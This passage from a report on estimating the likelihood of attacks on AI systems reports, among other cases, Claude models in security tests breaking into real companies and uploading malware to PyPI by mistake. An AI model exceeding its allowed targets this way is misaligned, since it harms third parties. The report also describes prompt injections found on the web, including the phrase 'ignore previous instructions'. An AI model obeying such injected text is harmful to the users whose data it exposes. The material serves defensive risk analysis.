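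These percentages describe opportunities for attack, most of which may go unused. They also cover only the access that practitioners knew about, mainly at companies in Europe and North America. The survey is even less informative about businesses like the shop with the email assistant, because it excluded people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT and did not include prompt injection among its six attacks.

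### Prompt injections on the public web

Prompt injection is easier to observe than most attacks, because people leave the text on public web pages. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 telltale phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions" and its variants. They also ran targeted searches on Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected machines. Roughly half of the 31,206 matches were harmless, such as tutorials about prompt injection. Two reviewers checked the matches and identified 15,387 genuine injections.

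Of these, 12,075 came from the 1.2 billion addresses. The other 3,312 came from the targeted searches, so they help show what injections look like but can't be used to estimate how common they are. The 12,075 were on 285 hosts (roughly, websites) out of 24.8 million, or about one host in 87,000. A few sites can therefore dominate the counts. One common injection, which asks the model to tell a story, appeared 1,463 times on two hosts.

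Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections by purpose. Some had more than one, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Keep AI systems from reusing content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI bot | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the instructions, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
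| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Many of these injections are hardly attacks in the usual sense. Site operators placed nearly 80% of them on their own sites, often to annoy or turn away programs that collect their content. Of the Common Crawl pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, about two thirds already contained an injection then. But some of the dangers that security engineers describe do occur. The researchers found 48 injections that promoted job candidates, much like the CV in David C's example. The 13 attempts to steal data mainly targeted customer-support agents, the kind of system the shop uses.

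Fifty-four templates made up 95% of the injections. The most common, with 3,504 copies, is a command for the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues conclude that defenders could achieve a lot by concentrating on these few templates. That is true of the injections they found, but they searched only for known phrases. David C expects attackers to avoid such phrases, and injections that do so would be missing from the data and would also get past a filter built from it. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound because they could also have missed disguised injections and ones in other languages.

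To test whether the injections work, researchers drew 100 different ones from the collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four formats, which makes 5,200 trials. The models followed the injection in 81 trials, or 1.6%. The highest rate, 8%, was for small models that received the page as plain text. Models whose weights are not public, such as GPT models, followed the injection in five of 800 trials.

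The format made a difference because 87% of the injections in the full collection were hidden from human visitors, for instance in tiny or invisible type. A model that receives the page's underlying code can detect signs of this, while plain text makes the injection look like part of the article. Some of the low rates are misleading, however, because about a fifth of the trials in which models received the code ended in an error, usually when the page was too long for the model. In six trials, a model warned about the injected instruction but still followed it.

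Neither 1.6% nor 8% is a good estimate of the danger to an agent with tools. The trials used text found on the web, much of it crude, and nobody adapted it to the model. Nasr and colleagues showed that attackers who can adapt their attacks do much better. The model's only task was also to write a summary, so the trials didn't test whether an injection could make an agent send an email or open a customer's record.

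Google published a similar scan in April 2026. It searched Common Crawl for known phrases, had its Gemini model classify the results, and then had people review them. It found pranks, attempts to promote a business, and instructions for AI agents to stay away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found commands to delete all the files on a user's computer and a small number of attempts to steal data. Most of these malicious injections appeared to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google saw few signs of the more advanced data-theft methods that security researchers published in 2025.

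Google's other main finding was that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate, they would triple in a year. But Google didn't publish the number of cases, and the increase could easily be chance if it was from 25 to 33, though not if it was from 2,500 to 3,300. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because AI systems are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can use AI agents to automate their work.

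Both scans found that most injections are crude, but the scans are less independent than they seem. Both relied on lists of known phrases and on Common Crawl, an archive that leaves out most social media and pages that require a login. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that the security company Forcepoint published evidence of injections in the same week as Google, and Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* also reports web-based injections in real use.

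None of this shows how many injections arrive by email. Someone who puts an injection on a web page usually can't know which model will read it or what tools that model has. An attacker who emails the shop has a particular target, can see the reply, and can try again with different wording. The shop would therefore learn more about email injections by checking its own inbox than by studying a billion web pages.

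### Passwords, suppliers and packages

Attackers can often get what they want from an AI company or its customers without attacking a model. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, human-resources and IT systems in less than 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The agents got in through third-party software.

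Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about how serious the intrusion was. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that Cathedral said the agents had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

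Even if Anthropic had made Claude perfectly resistant to prompt injection, Cathedral's agents would still have reached the customer details. A threat model that covered only the AI model would therefore miss intrusions like this one. But a single intrusion by researchers can't show how often criminals do the same.

Incidents during Anthropic's security tests involved similarly ordinary methods. In 2026, Claude models that were supposed to attack simulated companies attacked real ones by mistake. CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* quotes Anthropic's account of one case, in which the model had roughly 9,000 targets and eventually broke into one company's web application. It read login details from a debugging page left open to the internet and used SQL injection.

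In another case, a Claude model uploaded malware to PyPI, a public registry from which programmers install Python code. The model mistook the registry for part of the simulation. The Record reports that the package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, at least one of which belonged to a security company that automatically downloads new packages to check them for malware. An hour was long enough for the malware to reach real systems, as it was for the poisoned OpenClaw add-on.

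In these cases AI systems attacked ordinary software. The cases still matter to anyone defending an AI system, because AI systems also run on ordinary software. If somebody steals the password to the shop's database, it makes no difference how well the assistant resists injections. Attackers' use of AI may also make such intrusions more frequent. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which draws partly on Google's work for organisations that have been attacked, describes attackers shifting towards "industrial-scale" use of AI models.

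None of these sources counts both the intrusions that exploit a model and those that use conventional routes, so the ratio is unknown. The individual cases suggest only that the conventional routes still work, even against a company with as much security expertise as Anthropic.

### Public incidents and reported flaws

Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, compared public incidents with the problems that AI companies and researchers pay attention to. They started with 1,130 entries in the AI Incident Database, up to the end of 2024, and linked 320 of them to vendors in a sample of 264 AI companies. They then examined the topics of academic papers and the vendors' disclosure policies, which tell outsiders what kinds of security flaw they may report.

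Vendors and academics mostly dealt with technical flaws, while most of the public incidents concerned content safety, such as harmful output. Policies covered technical flaws much more often than content safety. Model extraction was in scope 90% of the time, adversarial examples (the altered inputs used for evasion) 80%, and prompt injection 71%. Harmful output was in scope 45% of the time, jailbreaking (in which users get a model to break its own rules) 27%, and false statements made up by a model 17%.

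The comparison between reported incidents and disclosure policies is too lopsided to show that companies are guarding against the wrong things. Journalists, users and researchers submit the incidents. Anyone can notice that a chatbot has given an offensive answer, but hardly anyone outside a company could notice that a competitor has copied its model. Many incidents also involve no attacker, such as when a biased hiring system harms applicants. Disclosure policies are meant for flaws that engineers can fix, and engineers can't remove a model's tendency to make things up the way they would fix a bug.

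The comparison is more useful as a warning against relying on either source alone. A team that relied on the database would expect mostly embarrassing or harmful output, while one that relied on disclosure policies would expect mostly technical attacks. Piao and colleagues also found that 36% of the vendors had no official channel for outsiders to report flaws in their products.

### A demanding attack that worked on Gmail

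Technically demanding attacks can succeed against real products. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* describes one on Gmail, which checks attachments in three stages. First, a fast scan looks for known malware. Next, several programs, including a machine-learning model called Magika, identify the file's type. Finally, a scanner that specialises in that type examines the file closely.

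The researchers, most of them at Google, attacked the second stage. If Magika misidentifies a malicious PDF as a Windows program, Gmail sends it to the wrong scanner. That scanner may not detect the threat, so the attacker doesn't have to fool the one that specialises in PDFs.

The researchers used gradients to calculate, for each byte of the file they were free to alter, which replacements would do most to push Magika towards a wrong answer. They tried a random selection of these, kept the best one, and repeated. They fooled Magika in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes. They then worked with Gmail's staff to confirm that malware altered this way could get through Gmail's entire system, and sent it only to themselves. The 90% figure applies to Magika alone, not to the entire system.

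The attack required full knowledge of the model, which was publicly available because Google had published Magika and Gmail used the same version. Gmail's exposure was unusual, but 7.7% of the 271 practitioners in the 2023 survey also said that outsiders could access their model.

The case also complicates the idea that attackers always have an easier option than a gradient attack, because for this system the gradient attack may have been the easier one. Disguising malware so that a specialised scanner misses it is laborious. Once somebody has written a program to change a few bytes, it runs quickly and works on the next file too.

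Google has since deployed a stronger version of the model, against which even a well-resourced attacker who changes 50 bytes succeeds only 20% of the time. The researchers know of very few cases in which real attackers have used gradients to harm a deployed system. They proved that such an attack was possible against a service with an enormous number of users, but nobody has shown that criminals ever tried it.

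### Attacks that nobody notices

Victims can report only the attacks they discover. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three companies that Claude models broke into during tests didn't notice. Three companies are far too few to estimate a general rate. But the models used basic methods that companies have had decades to prepare for, and the public learned of the intrusions because Anthropic disclosed them.

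Attacks on models can be even harder to spot than a successful phishing page, which leaves victims who complain. Someone who copies a model by querying it may look like a very active customer. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains the attacker's trigger, so an ordinary accuracy test can miss the backdoor.

Unequal detection can badly distort the record. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts to evade a phishing detector and 1,000 attempts to copy a model, known as model extraction. If defenders recognise half of the evasion attempts and 1% of the extraction attempts, the record will contain 500 cases of evasion and 10 of extraction. Evasion would look 50 times as common, although the two were equally frequent. Turning such counts into probabilities therefore requires an estimate of how many attacks of each kind defenders miss.

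Practitioners can't easily estimate how common attacks are. Respondents to the 2023 survey rated, from 1 to 100, how likely they were to notice an attack. Their answers were spread evenly around 50, which is consistent with guessing, and the researchers left them out of the analysis.

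## How well can the likelihood of an attack be estimated?

Statistical models now predict fairly well which published flaws in ordinary software attackers will use. Nobody has enough data to build such a model for most attacks on AI systems, so a team has to rely on judgement, a few recorded incidents, or the fact that it has recorded none.

### DREAD and the risk matrix

DREAD, which Mauri and Damiani used for the solar plants, turns judgement into a number by averaging five scores from 1 to 10. Some organisations add the scores instead, which ranks the threats in the same order.

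Suppose the shop scores two threats. In one, a skilled attacker gets the assistant to leak every customer's record. In the other, a stranger gets it to answer in rhyme.

| Threat | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of all records | 10 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 5.2 |
| Answers in rhyme | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 6.4 |

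The prank ranks higher because DREAD adds scores for likelihood to scores for impact, so a high likelihood can make up for almost no impact. Expected loss is likelihood multiplied by impact, so it stays small when the harm is trivial. A change to one score can also change the order. If a second analyst gave the leak 10 for discoverability instead of 2, its average would rise to 6.8 and it would rank first.

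A risk matrix, such as the grid in MATRA, grades likelihood and impact separately, then combines them into a rating. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) noted that organisations used these grids in areas ranging from terrorism to highway construction, although little rigorous research had tested whether they improved decisions. Cox also showed mathematically how they can go wrong.

The example below uses a three-by-three matrix that divides both scales at one third and two thirds, with losses measured as a fraction of the largest possible loss. Its ratings follow MATRA's grid.

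| Threat | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Grades (likelihood, impact) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.116 | Moderate, moderate | Moderate |
| Y | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.320 | Low, high | Moderate |
| Z | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.228 | Moderate, high | High |

X and Y get the same rating, though Y's expected loss is almost three times as large. Z gets a higher rating than Y, even though its expected loss is smaller. Moving the dividing lines between ratings would fix these cases but create similar ones, because any line separates some nearly identical threats.

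Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains a limit that Cox also proved on how the cells can be rated. In a consistent matrix, every threat with the top rating has a larger expected loss than every threat with the bottom rating. The cell for low likelihood and high impact includes threats whose probability, and therefore expected loss, is close to zero. The cell for low likelihood and low impact includes threats with an expected loss of up to $\tfrac13\times\tfrac13\approx 0.11$. If the low-impact cell has the bottom rating, the high-impact cell can't have the top one, so a threat like Y can't get the top rating.

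In security, the most common attacks often do little harm, and the most harmful ones are often rare. Cox found that when probability and loss are negatively correlated in this way, a risk matrix can produce worse decisions than choosing at random.

Wider bands reduce the problem if each covers a factor of ten, such as 0.1% to 1% and 1% to 10%. Adding the band numbers for likelihood and loss then gives the rough order of magnitude of the expected loss, since $\log(pL)=\log p+\log L$. The expected losses of two threats in the same cell can still differ by a factor of almost 100.

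Julian Talbot (2018), who writes on risk management, defends the matrix as a useful way to get timely results in a workshop, and thinks the discussion sometimes matters more than the rating. He also objects that critics examine poorly defined matrices apart from the information people put into them. He compares this to studying a drug's lethal dose in a laboratory, which doesn't show how patients use the drug.

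When data are thin, a range expresses uncertainty more clearly than a coarse grade. If the shop has never seen an injection, writing "4.7% a year" would suggest knowledge it doesn't have. A grade of "low" avoids this false precision, but so does a range such as "between 1% and 15%", which also shows how uncertain the estimate is. *Low* could mean 30% to one person and 0.1% to another, and on the matrix above it covers both. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for ranges and probability distributions instead of grades. The matrix is still a reasonable way to start a discussion, provided that nobody treats two threats with the same rating as equally serious.

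### Estimates from data on software flaws

Most publicly known software flaws are listed in a shared catalogue under a number called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Security teams can't fix them all at once, but they can use three kinds of data to choose which to fix first.

| Data | What it measures | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System | Severity from 0 to 10, based on how hard the flaw is to exploit and how much harm that would do | Doesn't predict whether anyone will try |
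| Lists of exploited flaws, such as the one kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA | Whether somebody has confirmed an attack | Records past attacks, and misses many |
| EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System | The probability that attackers will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days | Covers only flaws with a CVE number |

SANS, which trains security staff, illustrates the difference with two flaws. One scores 9.8 on CVSS but is in obscure software and is not being exploited. The other scores 6.5, and criminals are using it to spread ransomware. The second is more dangerous in practice, but a team that fixes flaws in order of CVSS score would start with the first.

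EPSS began as a spreadsheet formula with 16 variables and became a machine-learning model with more than 1,000. It learns from records of earlier attacks and from signs that attackers may be interested in a flaw, such as mentions on the web. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares it with the common rule of fixing every flaw that scores 7 or more on CVSS, using an EPSS threshold that covers about the same share of the flaws attackers exploited in the following 30 days.

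| Approach | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of exploited flaws covered | Share of fixes that address an exploited flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | 6% |
| EPSS | 6% | About the same | 47% |

Of the roughly 239,000 flaws compared, the CVSS rule selects about 121,000 for fixing and EPSS selects about 14,000. A fix chosen by EPSS is therefore about eight times as likely as one chosen by the CVSS rule to address a flaw that attackers use. Empirical Security helps build EPSS and sells support for it, so it has an interest in the result. But it publishes the scores for free, and anyone with records of later attacks can check them.

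According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, the version of EPSS released in June 2026 scored 0.633 on a measure of how well it ranks exploited flaws above the rest, compared with 0.514 for the previous version on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. The developers also improved the model's calibration. If it is well calibrated, about one in ten of the flaws given a 10% probability should turn out to be exploited. Teams need good calibration to multiply these probabilities by a loss and get a reliable expected loss.

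EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw anywhere, so even a perfectly calibrated score doesn't tell the shop how likely it is to be attacked. A flaw with a score of 90% poses no threat to a shop that doesn't run the affected software. If the shop does run it, the team still has to judge whether attackers can reach the flaw and whether another control would stop them.

### How many flaws do attackers use?

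The number of published flaws more than doubled in 2026. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that it had passed 100,000 by mid-November, citing the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to researchers who search for flaws with AI. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports VulnCheck's finding that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. A team that fixed flaws at random would fix about 70 for each one that attackers use.

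Flaws found with AI don't seem to be an exception. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%, by the middle of the year. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%.

The 1.4% depends heavily on who is counting. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that published flaws grew by 105% while additions to CISA's list grew by only 37%. On those figures, the exploited share fell by a third rather than staying the same. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*), an increase of about two thirds at an annual rate. EPSS's data show attacks on far more flaws, around 12,000 every month, because they include old flaws and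 attack attempts that never reach a public list.

Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of flaws and attacks, shows the two counts side by side but does not give a ratio. More organisations may now issue CVE numbers, so the number of published flaws can grow without any change in what attackers do. Attackers have also had less time to exploit recent flaws. The 1.4% is good evidence that attackers ignore most flaws, but a poor estimate of the chance that they will exploit a particular one.

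Lists of exploited flaws are also incomplete. In November 2026 VulnCheck set up decoy copies of OpenEMR, a free medical records program, in seven countries. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that attackers began exploiting five newly numbered flaws within 24 hours. Over 23 days the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws, none of which was on CISA's list of exploited flaws.

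The catalogue can also contain errors. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« Aucun risque pour la sécurité »*, describes a reported flaw in the database software SQLite, rated 10 out of 10 for severity, that an AI had made up. NIST, CISA and the Dutch cybersecurity centre all passed on the report, and SQLite's creator had to press for its removal.

### Weaknesses without a catalogue entry

EPSS works because thousands of organisations run the same software with the same flaw, the flaw has a CVE number, and sensors can recognise attempts to exploit it. Some weaknesses in AI systems meet these conditions. VulnCheck has confirmed attacks on tools for building models, gateways that pass requests to models, and software for running agents. A team can treat CVEs in these products like any others.

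The shop's most serious weakness is that a stranger's email can steer the assistant, and the assistant's account has access to every customer's record. This combination exists only in the shop's own design, so it has no CVE or EPSS score, and no supplier can issue a patch for it.

OWASP is developing a scoring system for weaknesses in AI agents, called AIVSS. The analyst starts with a CVSS score, raises it according to what the agent can do, and then lowers it for any mitigations. In version 0.8, OWASP gives the formula

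$$\text{AIVSS}=\left[C+(10-C)\times\frac{F}{10}\times T\right]\times M$$

where $C$ is the CVSS score. $F$ is the sum of ten factors, each of which the analyst scores as 0, 0.5 or 1:

- acting without human approval
- access to powerful tools
- control through ordinary language
- use of information about its surroundings
- unpredictable behaviour
- reasoning that nobody can trace
- memory
- changing identities
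- work with other agents
- ability to modify itself

$T$ is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the weakness, 0.97 if somebody has demonstrated an attack, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. $M$ runs from 1 for no mitigation down to 0.67.

Suppose the shop's weakness has a CVSS score of 6. The assistant gets 1 each for acting without approval and for control through ordinary language, and 0.5 each for tools, unpredictability, untraceable reasoning and memory, so $F=4$. With a demonstrated attack and no mitigation, the result is $6+4\times0.4\times0.97\approx7.6$, which OWASP classes as high.

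The score describes severity much better than likelihood. It would still round to 7.6 if criminals were attacking shops like this every day, and it would be 6.8, in the medium band, if the attack were only theoretical. OWASP chose 0.97 as the default because an attacker can often reuse a demonstrated injection without any programming, and AI can turn a published description into a working attack. Both are good reasons to believe that somebody could attack the shop, but they don't show that anybody will.

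Mitigation also has little effect on the score, since the strongest mitigation allowed would reduce it only to 5.1. In the earlier example, restricting the assistant to the sender's own record removed nearly all of the expected loss. To reflect that reduction, the shop would also have to revise the CVSS score.

OWASP warns users not to average the scores or to treat 9.7 as worse than 9.4. That's sensible, but the formula adds up ten graded factors as if each mattered equally. OWASP is also working on a version of SSVC, a method that leads the user through a decision tree to an action instead of a number. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, developed SSVC in response to the shortcomings of CVSS. A decision tree may suit agents better while nobody has the data to check a score.

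### What can a team learn from no recorded attacks?

Suppose 50 shops with similar assistants have kept records for four years and none has recorded a successful injection. Together they have 200 system-years of experience. If the likelihood is $p$ a year and the years are independent, the chance of seeing no attack is $(1-p)^{200}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest likelihood that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

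$$p = 1-0.05^{1/200}\approx 1.5\%$$

The figure of 1.5% a year is a 95% upper bound, and dividing 3 by the number of system-years gives nearly the same answer. The true likelihood could be far lower, so the record only shows that it is probably between zero and 1.5%. If an attack would cause a loss of $400,000, the expected loss is between zero and $6,000 a year.

The bound also holds only if the shops would have noticed any successful attack. If they detect only a share $d$ of successful attacks, the bound rises to roughly $1.5\%/d$.

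| Share of successful attacks detected | Upper bound on the yearly likelihood |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 1% | No useful bound |

Finally, the estimate assumes that conditions stay the same. If the assistants could open customer records only in the last of the four years, just 50 system-years are relevant and the bound is about 6%. The 50 shops may also share one supplier, in which case a single new injection could work against all of them at once. Their 200 system-years would then provide less information than 200 independent ones.

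### Incident databases in 2026

A team with no records of its own might look for public ones. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public sources and found large gaps. The AI Vulnerability Database, an open catalogue of weaknesses in AI, had 40 visible vulnerabilities and 10 reports. It has no entries for vulnerabilities after 2023, and it doesn't cover how organisations operate their systems. One of the reports describes a model that judged a neutral sentence differently depending on which country the sentence mentioned, which is a real problem but doesn't help a team estimate how often attacks happen.

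The AI Incident Database is much larger, with 1,366 incidents in March 2026. Its entries reliably include a title, a date and the organisation involved. But the fields most useful for threat modelling, such as the attacker's intent and how the system failed, are optional, and contributors fill them in inconsistently.

Even with better entries, a team couldn't calculate a likelihood from the databases, because they don't record how many systems were exposed. Twenty leaks from customer-service assistants in a year would be a rate of 1% if companies ran 2,000 such assistants, but 0.001% if they ran two million. The databases are more useful for finding threats that a team hadn't thought of.

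### When attacks become cheaper

Past attack rates are a poor guide when attacks become easier, and AI is making some of them easier. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first case in which it believed criminals had used AI to develop an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The attack bypassed the second login step in a popular administration tool, and the criminals planned to use it on a large scale. *Google a repéré des pirates qui laissent l’IA trouver et exploiter des failles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that by November, attackers were using AI for the whole process, from finding flaws in websites to exploiting them, and were mainly interested in French media and education sites.

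A small fall in cost can produce a sudden rise in attacks. In the earlier marketplace example, a fraudster had to spend about $72 to earn $50. If AI halves the cost of setting up an account, the fraudster spends about $37 and makes a profit. The marketplace's records from before the change would show hardly any successful fraud of this kind, so it could not have predicted the rise from them.

The evidence so far points more to faster attacks on some flaws than to a large overall increase in attacks. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its addition to the company's list of exploited flaws fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The number exploited within a month of publication stayed at roughly 200. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) describes a measurable change in the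 pace of both discovery and exploitation. In one case, researchers' AI agent discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's software. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within seven. Past rates are therefore still worth using, but the upper end of the estimate should allow for attacks that take fewer resources.

### Estimates good enough to act on

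Forecasts of the number of flaws show why a range is safer than a single figure. In February 2026 FIRST (2026), an international association of security teams, predicted about 59,000 new CVEs for the year, with a 90% chance that the total would fall between 30,000 and 118,000. The total passed the central figure long before December but was still within the range in mid-November. In September, experts cited by CISA projected 96,000 for the year, which the count passed in less than two months. A team that planned staffing for the upper end of FIRST's range would have coped better than one that relied on either single figure.

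The shop can do the same for its threats, with a reason for each range so that somebody can challenge it.

| Threat | Yearly likelihood | Reason for the range | Loss | Control | Expected loss removed per day of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An injected email leaks all records | 1% to 15% | No known case at the shop, but anyone can keep trying | $400,000 | Restrict access to records: 4 days, removes 95% | $950 to $14,250 |
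| A thief uses a staff password to copy the database | 2% to 10% | A common method, and some staff reuse passwords | $400,000 | Second login step: 1 day, removes 80% | $6,400 to $32,000 |
| Strangers' emails corrupt the retrained assistant | 0.1% to 2% | No known case at similar shops | $20,000 | Review the training data: 10 days, removes 50% | $1 to $20 |

The ranges for the first two threats overlap, so the shop can't be sure which control does more good per day of work. The third ranks last whichever values the shop picks from the ranges. The shop has 20 working days and the first two controls take five days together, so it should put in both, and their order hardly matters. More precise likelihood estimates wouldn't change that decision.

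The team should also vary the other inputs. If the second login step took three days instead of one, it would remove about $2,100 to $10,700 per day. The ranges would still overlap, and the third threat would still come last. Some inputs may also change together. For example, cheaper attacks could raise all three likelihoods, which would increase the expected losses but might not change the order.

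Each estimate needs a revision schedule, perhaps every three months, and a list of events that would prompt an earlier revision. For the shop, these events could include a new tool for the assistant, a published attack on a similar product, or a suspicious email in its inbox.

If the shop had time for only one of the first two controls, it would be worth narrowing the ranges before choosing. It could spend an hour checking whether a staff password alone opens the database from outside the office. If the password alone isn't enough, the likelihood of the second threat may be well below 2%, and restricting the assistant's access should come first.

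## When should an improbable attack come first?

An improbable attack can deserve priority simply because it would cause such a large loss, as threat F did in the 80-day budget. Multiplying likelihood by loss accounts for that case, but not for attackers who change their plans when they see the defences, irrecoverable losses, or threats missing from the list.

### Attackers who watch the defences

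Suppose an attacker can get into a company's systems through its website or through a supplier. A successful attack is worth 10 to the attacker through the website and 8 through the supplier, and the company loses whatever the attacker gains. The company has one unit of defence to divide between the routes. Putting a share $x$ of it on a route cuts the attacker's expected gain there by a fraction $x$.

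So far, every attack has come through the website. If the company therefore puts all its defence there, the attacker switches to the supplier and gains 8. The company has spent everything it had to reduce its loss from 10 to 8. It would do better to make the two routes equally unattractive. If $x$ is the share for the website, that means

$$10(1-x)=8x,\qquad x=\tfrac{5}{9}$$

With 5/9 of the defence on the website and 4/9 on the supplier, the attacker gains about 4.4 by either route.

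Game theorists call this kind of problem a security game. In the usual version, the defender commits to a plan, and the attacker observes it and picks the best target. The plan can be a random schedule, which helps when a control is useless if only partly applied. For example, an analyst who can watch only one route a day could watch the website on five days out of nine, chosen at random. The attacker may learn the proportions without knowing which route the analyst is watching that day.

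Revising the ranking every year wouldn't protect the company that ranks attacks by past frequency. In the year it guards the website, all the attacks come through the supplier. The next year it moves its defence to the supplier, and the attackers go back to the website. Its losses alternate between 8 and 10, an average of 9 a year, which is about twice what it would lose with the split.

This assumes that attackers watch the company's defences and can switch targets, but many can't or don't bother. Suppose that 90% of attackers try the website and 10% try the supplier, whatever the company does.

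| Plan | Average loss per attack, watchful attackers | Average loss per attack, opportunists |
|---|---|---|
| All defence on the website | 8 | 0.8 |
| 5/9 on the website, 4/9 on the supplier | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Past frequency is a much better guide against these opportunists. If the company faces a mixture of opportunistic and watchful attackers, the split becomes the better plan once slightly more than half are watchful. A small shop that mostly receives mass-produced scams should probably rely on past frequency, while a company that a competitor or a government has singled out should not.

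RAND's (2024) advice on protecting AI models from theft fits this distinction. RAND considers "prioritizing the most common attack vectors" key to defending against professionals who make opportunistic attempts. It recommends defending every kind of attack route against more capable attackers, because money spent on stopping malicious code doesn't make up for a gap in physical security or an employee who takes bribes.

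The calculation changes if the company's loss differs from the attacker's gain. Suppose an attack through the supplier would cost the company 50 but is still worth only 8 to the attacker. If the company puts 56% of its defence on the website, the attacker slightly prefers the supplier (4.48 against 4.4), and the company's expected loss is 28. If it divides the defence equally, the attacker prefers the website, and the expected loss is only 5. The company can't know the attacker's preferences to within a percentage point, so it should give the supplier somewhat more defence than the calculation requires.

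### Losses that nobody can undo

Expected loss is an average over many years or many organisations. It works well for losses that a company can absorb, because good and bad years balance out, but less well for a loss that would bankrupt the company, which would then have no later years to make up for it.

A hypothetical company with $20m can afford only one of two controls. A fraud control would reduce expected loss by $80,000 a year. A backup system would reduce it by $50,000 a year, by cutting the yearly probability of a $50m disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. The fraud control ranks higher by expected loss, but the disaster would bankrupt the company. The chance of that over ten years is about 2% without the backup system and just under 1% with it. If the owners won't accept more than a 1% chance per decade, they have to choose the backup system and give up $30,000 a year in expected savings.

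A stricter approach would ignore probability and choose the plan with the least bad worst outcome. That doesn't help here, because the worst outcome under either plan is a $50m loss. If a control could rule out the disaster completely, the same approach would justify buying it at almost any price, even if the chance of disaster were one in a billion. Limiting the probability of ruin avoids both problems, but it requires estimating a very small probability. The company can use the top of its estimated range, because an underestimate could lead to ruin, while an overestimate would only waste money.

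The company also can't lose more than the $20m it has, so the backup system is worth only $20,000 a year to its owners. Customers, creditors and others would bear the remaining $30m in losses from the disaster. A company that ranks threats by its own expected loss may therefore rank this one too low, even if all its probabilities are right.

### Theft of a model's weights

The theft of a leading laboratory's model weights is the clearest example in AI of a loss that can't be undone, because the laboratory can't make the thief delete the copy. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), the thief could remove the model's safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version widely. Running a stolen model is also far cheaper than training one. In 2024 RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million and nearly $200 million for two leading models, and put the cost of running such a model at less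 than half a cent per thousand tokens.

RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal weights. It sorted attackers into five categories by capability and defined a security level for each.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and completely untargeted attempts | A second login step, least privilege |
| SL2 | Professionals who make moderate or opportunistic efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
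| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that makes weights harder to copy, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

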